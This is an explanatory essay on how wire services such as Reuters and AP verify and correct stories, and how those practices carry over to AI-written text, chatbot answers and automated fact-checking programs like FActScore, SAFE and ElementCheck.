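Maguire is right that no agency can witness everything, and customers may want to know that a major broadcaster is reporting a death. The handbook makes a stronger case for repeating another outlet's report when it is moving a market. Reuters must then tell its customers at once and say that it is still checking the story, because the market has moved whether or not the story is true. That argument does little to justify repeating the report of the gun battle, since a reporter could have called the Coast Guard. An outlet's good reputation is a poor substitute for evidence that a reporter can get with a single call, though a reasonable one when the evidence is out of reach.

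Neither Maguire nor the critics were discussing AI, but a program that searches the web has the same choice. If it finds a news article about a court ruling, it can cite the article or look for the ruling. The article may be accurate and its publisher reputable, but reading the ruling would show whether the reporter understood it.

### Stories from a template

Software writes some wire stories. AP has experimented for a decade with simple forms of AI that turn sports box scores and company earnings reports into short news stories, according to an AP report in Fortune (2023). AP began automating earnings stories in 2014 and soon increased its output from about 300 a quarter to about 3,000.

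The simplest such program fills gaps in sentences that people wrote in advance. An invented template might read: "[Company] reported a quarterly profit of [amount], [up/down] from [amount] a year earlier." Before the program goes live, an editor can check three things:

- The data supplier is trustworthy, and its figures come from the companies' own announcements.
- Each figure goes into the right gap, so that revenue doesn't appear as profit.
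- The wording suits every case, including a loss, an unchanged profit and a missing number.

Once these hold, the editor has in effect checked every story the program will write, because the program can produce only a limited number of sentences and somebody has read them all. Human wire reporters already had a version of this arrangement. Reuters normally requires a source in every alert but makes an exception for routine company results and scheduled economic figures, whose official origin is obvious.

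This approach can fail in a case that nobody anticipated. In June 2017 Quakebot, a Los Angeles Times program that wrote reports from the US Geological Survey's automatic notices, announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925, but an update to the historical record had set off a notice as if it were new.

The data came from a highly respected official source, and the template worked as designed, but the people who set up the program had assumed that a notice always meant a recent earthquake. A simple date check would have caught the mistake, since the notice gave the year as 2025, eight years in the future. A call to someone in Santa Barbara would have caught it too. A template's errors are easier to keep from recurring than a reporter's, because once an editor finds the cause, a single repair prevents the same error in every later story.

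### When a language model writes the sentences

A language model can work from the same data feed as a template, but nobody has read its sentences in advance. Take the Harwick library again, this time with the correct records to work from: a 6–3 vote on Tuesday and a 1913 opening. A template would put those facts into a fixed sentence. A language model might write:

> Harwick's council narrowly voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library after 113 years, as more readers turn to e-books.

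The tally and the day are right. The figure of 113 years is also right if the year is 2026, though it doesn't appear in the records. "Narrowly" is a dubious description of a two-to-one majority, and the claim that readers are turning to e-books has no source. An editor who had approved both the data feed and the model would still have to read this sentence.

Testing a sample in advance helps, but it gives only an estimate of the error rate, whereas the template came close to a guarantee. If an editor reads 1,000 of the model's stories and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For an agency with AP's output, that could mean six faulty stories a day. The estimate also holds only while the model stays the same and new stories resemble those in the sample.

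Several wire-service rules are still useful. A publisher can restrict the model to approved sources, such as the council's own minutes. This keeps out rumours and anonymous tweets, but approving a source does not verify each claim taken from it. The editors who handled the Poland tip knew the source was generally acceptable and took that as approval of the particular claim. A publisher that relies on a list of trusted websites can make the same mistake.

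Required attribution also works for machine-written text. If every sentence must point to a record, the model has to cite something for the e-books or leave them out. It may wrongly cite the minutes, so a person or another program must still check them. The citation makes that much faster because the checker knows which document to read.

Exact matching is the most mechanical of the three. A program can search for each quotation in the transcript and each figure in the data, and flag anything it does not find. Invented quotations can reach print even at a large newspaper. A New York Times correction in 2026 revealed that an article by its Canada bureau chief contained a quotation fabricated by AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). A search of a recording's transcript would not find invented words, so an editor would know to ask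 about them.

The program has to match quotations strictly. Reuters lets its journalists delete a redundant word from a quotation if the sense stays the same, but a program that tolerated missing words would also pass omissions that reverse the meaning. One of the handbook's sample corrections concerns a speaker who said, "The economy is not growing," and was quoted without the "not".

In the Harwick sentence, a strict match would approve the 6–3 vote and wrongly flag the 113 years. It would miss "narrowly" and the e-books, since neither is a figure or a quotation. Matching is easy enough to run on everything and catches some of the most damaging inventions, but a person still has to read the words between the figures and quotations.

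### How the agencies handle AI copy

Under AP's first rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, staff could not use ChatGPT and similar programs to create publishable content and had to treat their output as unvetted source material, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. Reuters' ranking would put such a source below an anonymous one, because an anonymous source must at least have direct knowledge of the facts or represent somebody who does. AP's Amanda Barrett wrote in *Standards around generative AI* that the agency's journalists remained responsible for accuracy and fairness.

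AP later relaxed the ban for a few experiments, including translating stories from English into Spanish and generating summaries and headlines, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. Each experiment starts with an AP journalist's work, and an AP journalist edits the result before publication. These are sensible places to begin because the editor can compare the output with a finished story. A claim that appears in the summary but not in the story is wrong or at least unsupported, and the editor can see this without contacting a source.

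By July 2026 AP had expanded its list of permitted uses. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may use AI for early research, transcription, translation, document summaries, headlines, story summaries, spelling and grammar, and search optimisation. AI may not replace original reporting, the verification of sources, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces. Some of these uses are harder to check than others. An editor can compare a headline with its story in seconds, but a summary of a 300-page report may leave out the most important page, and only somebody who has read the report would notice.

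AP reviews its AI guidance monthly and updates it every six months, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. The newsletter also quotes AP's Aimee Rinehart as saying in March 2025 that many of the businesses AP serves objected to generative AI. Jane Barrett, the head of product at Reuters, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* that AI moves so fast that publishers have to keep reviewing their policies. A policy does not show how well the reviewing works, and in August 2023 AP had no metrics yet for the performance of its AI-assisted reporting, as Poynter (2023) noted.

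Reviewing AI output is also harder when its history doesn't reach the editor. Kunova (2026) writes in *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?* that newsroom AI tools do not pass information to one another well, so journalists have to transfer it by hand. AP and Reuters want a shared standard that would connect the tools from newsgathering to publication. If the standard also recorded who had approved a source, and for which story, an editor would not have to guess what a colleague meant by "vetted".

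## Publishing first and correcting afterwards

Correcting stories after publication takes little time because the newsroom works only on those in which somebody has found a mistake. If a wire service publishes 2,000 stories a day, learns of errors in five of them, and needs an hour to correct each one, corrections take five hours a day. An extra hour of checking on every story would take 2,000 hours.

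Readers find many of the errors, and some of them know more than the newsroom does. The town clerk in Harwick would see at once that the vote was 6–3, not 7–2. An editor can then correct the online story itself. In Granite State News Collaborative's *What happens when a mistake is made?*, Tom Haines, who teaches journalism at the University of New Hampshire, argues that a quick correction lets most people see the right information. That is plausible for a feature that people read for weeks, but less so for a wire alert, which a trader may act on within seconds.

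A published correction also leaves a record. The Online News Association points out that a journalist who only deletes a mistaken tweet has not acknowledged the error, and the misinformation can go on spreading. In 2014 The Washington Post instead posted a new tweet with the correct Senate vote on a farm bill, 68 to 32, and said its previous count was wrong.

Correcting after publication depends on readers reporting errors and editors acting on the reports. News Literacy Project's *Did You Know?* cites research from 2005 which suggested that many people who notice errors never contact the newsroom, and that newsrooms often ignored those who did. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent accuracy questionnaires to newspapers' sources. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007), 130 of them had asked for a correction but only four corrections appeared, and no paper corrected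 more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. Correction takes newsrooms little work partly because they leave so many errors uncorrected.

Relying on complaints also favours people who know whom to call. One remedy is to tell every reader clearly how to request a correction, as the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* recommends.

### How Reuters and AP correct a story

Reuters submitted its corrections policy to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) as evidence that it corrects mistakes openly. The policy divides errors into three classes, which the table illustrates with invented mistakes in a story about the Harwick library.

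| Procedure | When Reuters uses it | Harwick example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A factual error changes the story's meaning or damages its credibility | The vote was 6–3, not 7–2 |
| Refile | A minor error has no bearing on how readers understand the news | Margaret Doyle is 71, not 72 |
| Withdrawal, or "kill" | The story is totally wrong, or too flawed to correct | The council never voted |

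Reuters chooses between a correction and a refile based on the consequences of the error, not the number of letters in it. It would refile a story to restore a missing "executive" to someone's title, or if the story had called a senior vice president a vice president. It would issue a correction if the story had dropped the "not" from "not guilty" or called a chief executive the chief financial officer. When in doubt, staff are to issue a correction.

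At Reuters, a reporter can write a correction, but a regional editing desk must publish it, even if the bureau sent the original story straight to customers. The correction may therefore get more scrutiny than the story did. A line at the top must explain exactly what changed and include the word "corrects" or "correcting". If the source supplied the wrong information and admits it, Reuters labels the correction "official" so that customers know whose mistake it was.

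Wire stories go through many versions, so an editor could easily remove an error, such as a misquotation, in a later update without mentioning it. Reuters forbids this. It also gives any update that follows a correction a new number in its system, so that the corrected version stays on customers' screens instead of being replaced by the next one.

Withdrawing a story takes more people. A Reuters reporter must consult the bureau chief or a specialist editor, as well as the head of the regional desk. The notice gives the reason and says whether a replacement will follow. Publishing the notice removes the story from Reuters' own terminals. The online desk gets a separate email with instructions to take down every version on the web and ask online customers to do the same.

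That can be too slow when a false alert is moving a market. The bureau responsible may then send an immediate warning, but the alert stays in place until the desk withdraws it. One of the policy's sample warnings concerns an automated alert that reported a rise in interest rates when the central bank had announced nothing.

The Associated Press (AP) requires staff to label a correction as a "correction". They may not describe fixing a factual error as "recasts", "fixes", "clarifies", "minor edits" or "changes". A reader who sees "updated" above a story cannot tell whether AP has learned something new or got something wrong. Staff must report serious errors to a supervising editor as soon as possible, including errors in a colleague's work. Some will be reluctant, and the American Press Institute recommends disciplining anyone who hides a mistake and praising people who correct theirs quickly.

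Editors disagree about how much a notice should contain. Peggy Ackerman of NewsGuard, which rates news sites, told the Center for Journalism Ethics that a good correction gives the right information without repeating the wrong. Kirstie Hettinga, a professor at California Lutheran University, would leave out the cause of the error because, in her view, readers don't care about it. Omitting these details keeps a notice short and avoids spreading a falsehood further, but somebody who has already used the story needs to know which statement to discard. The newsroom also needs to know the cause to prevent the next mistake. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 newspaper corrections and found that only 30% specified when the error had appeared, and very few described how it had happened. A short public notice and a fuller internal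 record would serve both purposes.

Some corrections fix a claim's attribution but leave readers unable to tell whether the claim is true. Columbia Journalism Review reprinted one from AP about a woman who had helped smuggle Jews out of Lebanon in the 1950s. AP had written that she had a romance with a French intelligence agent. In the correction, AP said that it should have attributed this to a book, and that her family called it entirely false.

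### 149 corrections and their copies

In July 2017 AP reported that the Ukrainian journalist Volodymyr Volovodyuk had been beaten to death, but he had survived the attack. AP corrected the story six days later. The following March, Poynter still found the uncorrected version on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News, Fox News and six other outlets.

Poynter then counted every correction on AP's website between 20 January and 19 February 2018 and found 149, or about five a day. At 2,000 stories a day, AP would have published about 62,000 in that time, so it corrected about one story in 400. This rate leaves out errors that nobody reported. Uncorrected versions of more than half of the 149 stories were still online elsewhere, including at CBS News and The Chicago Tribune.

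The copies escape correction because each subscriber pastes the wire story into its own publishing system, where it can cut the text and adapt it to house style. The copy then has no connection to the original. AP sends out a correction and asks subscribers that used the story to carry it, but somebody at each outlet has to notice the request, find the article and change it. AP's John Daniszewski told Poynter that this was the outlets' responsibility. AP cannot edit The Seattle Times, but an outlet that relies on wire copy because it has few staff may also have nobody watching for corrections.

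Poynter considered more fact-checking and tighter editing the most effective solution, and the most expensive. It also proposed three cheaper ones:

- **Embedded stories.** The outlet would display the wire service's own copy, much as a website displays a YouTube video, so one repair would change every version. But outlets could no longer adapt the text, and it would not work in print.
- **Automatic notices.** The outlet would keep its own text with a snippet of code attached. The code would ask a central server whether the story had changed and, if so, add a notice to the page.
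- **A shared reporting channel.** Readers and subscribers everywhere could report a problem directly to the wire service, which would see all the complaints about a story in one list.

Automatic notices look the most practical of these, since they warn readers without requiring an editor to rewrite anything. They would still not reach anyone who had already read the story and didn't return to it.

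Old copies can also mislead a program that searches the web. A program that looked up Volovodyuk in early 2018 could have found nine outlets reporting him dead and one reporting him alive. The nine were all repeating a single AP story, so their agreement was worth no more than one report. Poynter was writing about human readers, but an AI system that treats the number of matching pages as confirmation has the same problem. It would need to trace the copies to their origin and look there for a correction.

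### What a correction does to its readers

A correction should make people's beliefs more accurate, but editors worry that it will also reduce trust in the outlet. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment, led by Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College, that found both effects.

The researchers showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed with a tweet from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The man was real, and both CBC and The New York Times had retracted stories based on his claims. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction by CBC, a critic's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither.

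Among people who saw neither the critic's tweet nor CBC's retraction, 63% still thought it accurate that a Canadian had become an executioner. The figure was 53% among those who saw only the tweet and 19% among those who saw only the retraction. Part of the difference between the two messages may come from their wording, because CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short while the critic only raised doubts. Seeing both messages reduced belief less than seeing the retraction alone, perhaps because the second message confused people.

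Trust in CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction, equivalent to one person in nine moving down a single step. In standardised terms, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times as large as the loss of trust. This is a very good result for the public, but the outlet may see it differently, because its readers benefit while it loses trust. Retracting still reduced trust when there was also criticism from outside. The critic's tweet alone reduced trust by 0.06 points, and both messages together reduced it by 0.14 to 0.17.

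The experiment used one story and an outlet that many Americans barely know, and it measured trust immediately after the retraction. Later experiments also found that corrections work, but their results on trust differ. In two experiments reported in *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, participants heard news reports that the source either corrected or left uncorrected. Self-correction made people rely less on the false claim but did not change how trustworthy they found the source. *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026) tested corrections to science and technology articles on 178 people and found that the corrections lowered the author's perceived expertise. Explaining why corrections are valuable raised trust in the article and its author, and offset some of the damage to trust in journalism.

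Corrections therefore seem to reduce trust only slightly, and the effect may depend on what the outlet corrects and how it explains itself. Staying silent about errors may not protect its reputation anyway. Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, cites research in which fewer than half of American adults said that journalists admit their mistakes and take responsibility for them at least some of the time.

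### CNET's 77 articles

In January 2023 the technology site CNET had to correct articles drafted by an AI program. Its personal finance section had been testing the program, which was built in-house, to write short explainers on subjects such as savings accounts. According to the Australian trade magazine B&T, editors with expertise in the subject were supposed to review and fact-check every article before it was published.

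One CNET article suggested that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year. The saver would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. Because the sentence reads well and contains the right number, an editor skimming for style could easily miss the error. CNET labeled its notice "Correction" but wrote that it had corrected the article "to clarify" the point, a word AP forbids for a factual error.

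MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* reports that CNET reviewed all the program's articles after somebody pointed out a mistake. The 77 articles made up about 1% of the site's content. Of these, 41 ended up with corrections, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, said a small number had needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names or vague wording, and some contained phrases that were "not entirely original". Either an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed the copied text.

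CNET did not say how many corrections were substantial and how many minor, as a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News noted, so the corrections don't show that half the articles were seriously false. A comparison with AP's one story in 400 also doesn't show how much worse the machine was, because CNET reread everything the program had written, whereas AP corrected the errors that came to its attention. If AP had reread a month of its own stories as closely, it would probably have issued more than 149 corrections.

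The best part of CNET's response was its review of all 77 articles, because one program had drafted them all and a serious mistake in one was a reason to suspect the rest. CNET also paused the program until it had more confidence in both the tool and its own editing. Other publishers of machine-written text can do the same if they record which program wrote which article. Reviewing every article is manageable for 77, but for 77,000 a publisher would have to check a sample or use another program to find the most likely errors.

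### Correcting a chatbot's answer

CNET's articles had fixed web addresses, so an editor could correct the text and later readers would see the correction. A chatbot's answer goes to one person and leaves no public copy. Suppose three people ask a chatbot when the Mill Road library in Harwick opened. It tells the first 1931, the second "the early thirties" and the third 1913, which is correct. If the first person finds the mistake, there is no page to correct and no way to let the second person know.

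To correct errors after publication as a newspaper does, the provider would need, among other things, a log of past answers that it can search by meaning, since a search for "1931" would miss "the early thirties". Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then normally removes them within 30 days. It automatically deletes temporary chats within the same period. If an error surfaces two months later, the provider may therefore be unable to identify some of the people who received it. Keeping everything for longer would help with corrections but would also mean storing more of people's private conversations.

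The provider would also have to notify the people who received the error. It could post a message in the original conversation, but by then the user may have pasted the answer into a report, where it is as hard to reach as an old wire story. Who makes the correction may matter too. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" bot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

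All three methods changed beliefs about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage the bot's credibility. No group talked to a bot that made no mistake, so their comparison supports only the narrower claim that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives. The researchers also planted the error and scripted the correction, whereas a real chatbot would first have to detect its error.

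Finally, the provider would have to fix the cause of the error. If the chatbot took 1931 from a web page, the page's owner can correct it, or the provider can stop using that page. If the date came from the model's training, the provider has to change the model or add a filter to its answers, then test the fix with many differently worded questions.

In January 2026, after the Guardian found misleading health information in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results, Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removals. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of the questions could still produce a summary. Google had withdrawn its answers to particular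 questions, and the underlying claims could reappear in answers to others. It also declined to comment on individual removals, so the public learned of them from the press, whereas Reuters would have had to publish a reason for them.

OpenAI has a formal procedure for correcting errors, but only in personal information. Its privacy policy warns users not to rely on the accuracy of its models' output. People who find false statements about themselves can ask for a correction or removal, which OpenAI will consider based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Margaret Doyle could use this procedure if ChatGPT got her age wrong, but nobody could use it to correct the library's opening date.

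Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, Doyle would have to supply links to the conversations in which the false statement appeared, detailed reasons and proof of identity. The links are an obstacle because the conversation may belong to a stranger. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence in the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", whereas a newspaper can send a reporter to check them. A successful request keeps the information out of future answers but does not change the websites it may have come from. The procedure does not include notifying people who have already read the false statement.

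Removal also has a different result from correction. A newspaper that had printed the wrong age would print the right one, while ChatGPT might stop giving an age. That is enough to protect Doyle, but anyone who had already read the wrong age would go on believing it. A task force of European regulators found that OpenAI's measures helped with transparency but were not enough to meet the legal requirement that personal data be accurate, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

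OpenAI's privacy figures for California list 76,626 correction requests, of which it completed 75,560 at least in part, with an average response time under 72 hours. These requests concern personal data under privacy law, and OpenAI may refuse one because it cannot verify the account. The figures do not count the false answers OpenAI has corrected, or the people who learned that an answer they received was false.

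## Using AI systems to check AI-written text

A chatbot's mistakes are hard to correct after people have read them, so it would be better to catch them first, but there are too few human checkers to do this. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes an average of 23 seconds to find the claims in a machine-written answer, search the web and judge each claim. One copy could check 2,000 answers, the number of stories AP publishes in a day, in about 13 hours, and ten copies could do it in a little over an hour.

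Hiring more checkers cannot keep pace with machine-written text. A newsroom must find and train twice as many people to do twice as much checking, whereas a language model can write twice as much on request. A fixed staff will therefore read a shrinking share of the text. To keep that share constant, checking has to expand as easily as writing does, and using a checker built from the same kind of model is the only apparent way to achieve this.

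The alternative to a machine check is often no check. Machine-written news is most common at small newspapers, which are unlikely to call everyone in a story. If a program catches half of the false claims in an article that nobody would otherwise have checked, the article improves, provided that the editor doesn't treat a pass as proof that the article is accurate.

This is a good argument about quantity, but it holds only if the program's verdicts are useful. Those verdicts depend on several steps, any of which can go wrong.

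### How decompose-and-verify works

Most automatic checkers split a text into claims and test each against evidence, a method called decompose-and-verify. Suppose a model writes: "Harwick's council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library. It opened in 1931 and was much loved." As before, the vote was really 6–3 and the library opened in 1913.

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model goes through the text and lists the statements that evidence could confirm or refute. Here it might find four: the council voted to close the library, the vote was on Tuesday, the tally was 7–2, and "it opened in 1931". "Much loved" is an opinion, so many programs leave it out.
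2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "It opened in 1931" becomes "The Mill Road library in Harwick opened in 1931".
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The program uses the claim as a search query and collects, for example, the short extracts that Google displays for the first ten results.
4. **Judge support.** A model compares the claim with the extracts and labels it "supported" or "unsupported". Some programs divide "unsupported" into "refuted" and "not enough information".
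5. **Compute a score** for the whole text.

The simplest score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. If the search confirms the closure and the day but not the tally or the year, the Harwick text has a precision of 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

Precision on its own rewards a model for saying very little. "Harwick has a library" would score a perfect 1. Researchers therefore combine it with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target, *K*. The target is often the median number of claims in the answers that they are comparing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, use these definitions, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims:

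- precision = *S* ÷ *T*
- recall = *S* ÷ *K*, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table applies them to three invented texts, with *K* set at 20.

| Text | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| B | 25 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Text B gets the highest score although it has seven unsupported claims and text A has only two. This ranking makes some sense for comparing models, the score's usual purpose. But a publisher of text B would have to answer for all seven claims, and would find a list of them more useful than the score.

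The choice of *K* also matters. Amatya and colleagues found that taking the median from a different group of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. Rajendhran and colleagues' formula counts unsupported claims towards recall, so a model could raise its recall by inventing claims.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known early version of the method in *FActScore*. They had three systems of the time write biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to divide the biographies into individual claims and check each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

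The human work cost $4 per biography of 110 to 150 words, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its overall scores came within 2% of the human ones, but it could still have misjudged more than 2% of the facts, because opposite errors cancel out. For example, a checker that wrongly passes ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others gets the total exactly right.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore makes three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come close enough to meeting these assumptions, but news often doesn't. Reuters treats a dropped "not" in "not guilty" very differently from a slightly wrong job title, while FActScore would count each as one unsupported fact.

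Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It checked claims against the open web instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its language model and a commercial service to get Google results. It extracted claims, rewrote vague references, dropped claims irrelevant to the question, and searched for the rest.

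Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on some 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, and it agreed with the freelancers on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE cost about 19 cents per text, a twentieth of the human price. Some of the disagreement may be because the freelancers used Wikipedia while SAFE searched the whole web. The result also reflects the freelancers' mistakes as much as SAFE's ability, since looking up dozens of small facts is tedious and people who do it for an hourly wage make mistakes.

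Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's relevance test discarded checkable claims and that its developers had evaluated it only on biographies. They also estimated that the fixed instructions for two of its steps cost $1.70 per 100 claims, which is hard to reconcile with 19 cents for a whole text unless they assumed a more expensive model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, counted an average of 125 language model calls and 94 web searches for each answer SAFE checked.

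VeriScore, a program by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that can be checked against a reliable outside source. It still needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer of 14 sentences, and takes roughly 100 seconds. VeriFastScore extracts and judges the claims in a single model call. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, but the average times they give, 104 and 23 seconds, make it only 4.5 times as fast.

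### Splitting a text without changing its meaning

A checker can correctly reject a claim that the text never made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A program might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations", find that Smith opposes regulating AI, and reject the original sentence even though it is true.

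The program can also make the opposite mistake and approve a claim using evidence about the wrong person. If "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", for example, a search may turn up a man named Miller who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson want extracted claims to meet three conditions:

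- They follow from the original text.
- Together they cover everything in it that can be verified.
- They keep whatever context could change the verdict.

To test the last of these, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and check whether the verdicts differ. This is more useful than asking people whether a claim looks complete, because a claim like "John Smith supports government regulations" can look complete even though a search would show that it needs more context.

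Their own program, Claimify, also looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the question, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. In tests on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the source. But when Claimify skips an ambiguous sentence, any clear parts go unchecked too. A newsroom using such a program should send the skipped sentences to an editor, who would probably want to rewrite them anyway.

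The number of claims a text is split into also matters. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of splitting the same material. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims, the DyDecomp system 1.7, and the paper's own trained model 8.1. The trained model led to the best verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 71.75%, about six points above each of the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to a checker's performance on supported and unsupported text. The trained model beat VeriScore's instructions by only two points, so a sensible prompt achieves most of the improvement.

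Splitting a sentence into too many claims does harm partly because Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if all of its claims are. Suppose a checker recognises a true claim 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated. A true sentence then passes about 90% of the time if it is split into two claims, but only about 60% of the time if it is split into ten. With too few claims, the checker can miss a false detail in a long statement that is mostly right.

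ElementCheck avoids much of the splitting. It maps which people, things and dates each sentence connects, and checks simple sentences whole. In complicated sentences it checks each connection separately, then searches again for any that remain doubtful. It needed 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, about a fifth of SAFE's total. On sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, they were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported, at about 74% each. ElementCheck was better at separating refuted claims from unproven ones, a distinction an editor would want.

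### Finding the evidence and reading it

An AI fact-checker can be less accurate with poor evidence than with none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of the open model Llama 3.1 judge climate claims from social media, either alone or with scientific abstracts found by a simple keyword search. The abstracts made the models' verdicts less accurate. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that poor search results mislead a model when informal claims are worded very differently from the scientific evidence. Across the models they tested, replacing search results with human-picked evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

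More evidence does not solve this. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, caught fewer unsupported sentences when Wang and colleagues gave it twenty search extracts instead of ten, and fewer still when they gave it passages from full web pages.

The position of the evidence can also affect a model's accuracy. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models the correct evidence for each claim, but surrounded it with filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the length of the filler and put the evidence at eleven points in it. The models generally did best when the evidence was at the beginning or the end, and their accuracy tended to fall as the text grew longer.

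In one of these tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of claims correctly without any evidence. It reached about 75% with the evidence at the start or end of the text, but never got above 63% with the evidence in the middle, so evidence placed there helped little or not at all. The accuracy of a larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, varied much less with the position of the evidence.

Today's leading models are far stronger than these, but they still have the problem to some degree. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six of them on answering questions, a task close to checking claims. All six lost accuracy when the evidence was buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 82.9% to 78.9%. A checking program should therefore give the model a few well-chosen extracts, with the best ones first.

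Some programs check claims without outside evidence by asking the same model the same question several times and seeing which claims recur, on the theory that invented claims vary more between answers than learned ones. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that this generally works better claim by claim than sentence by sentence. One of the simplest methods, checking whether each of the other answers implies the claim, did as well as more elaborate ones. Comparing answers takes little effort and can pick out suspicious claims, but a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it every time.

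### How accurate current checkers are

Current models perform very well when they have the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry to a contest on checking scientific claims, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest single models. The combined system scored up to 98.2% on the blind test. The claims came in related pairs, and the system used the pairing, which a newsroom could not do.

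Results are much weaker in other settings. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested seven commercial models as fact-checkers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on true and false claims, ranged from 62% for GPT-5.4 mini to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 50% for guessing. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, called about 70% of true claims false. Given their balanced accuracy, they must also have caught more than 90% of false claims, but with so many false alarms, an editor would soon start ignoring their warnings.

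The ElementCheck results show how much the set-up matters. Wang and colleagues used 5,020 sentences that people had already checked, all taken from AI-written answers. The table gives the share of each kind of sentence that the program handled correctly.

| Set-up | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one search | 94.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a second search where in doubt | 88.9% | 52.0% |
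| GPT-4o mini, full ElementCheck | 86.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1, full ElementCheck | 67.0% | 79.8% |

The program in the first row was right on 79% of sentences, slightly worse than a program that approved everything, since about four-fifths of the sentences were supported. A second search made the largest difference, just as a human checker learns more by making another call than by rereading the same clipping. Switching to GPT-5.1 caught many more errors, but the program then rejected a third of the supported sentences.

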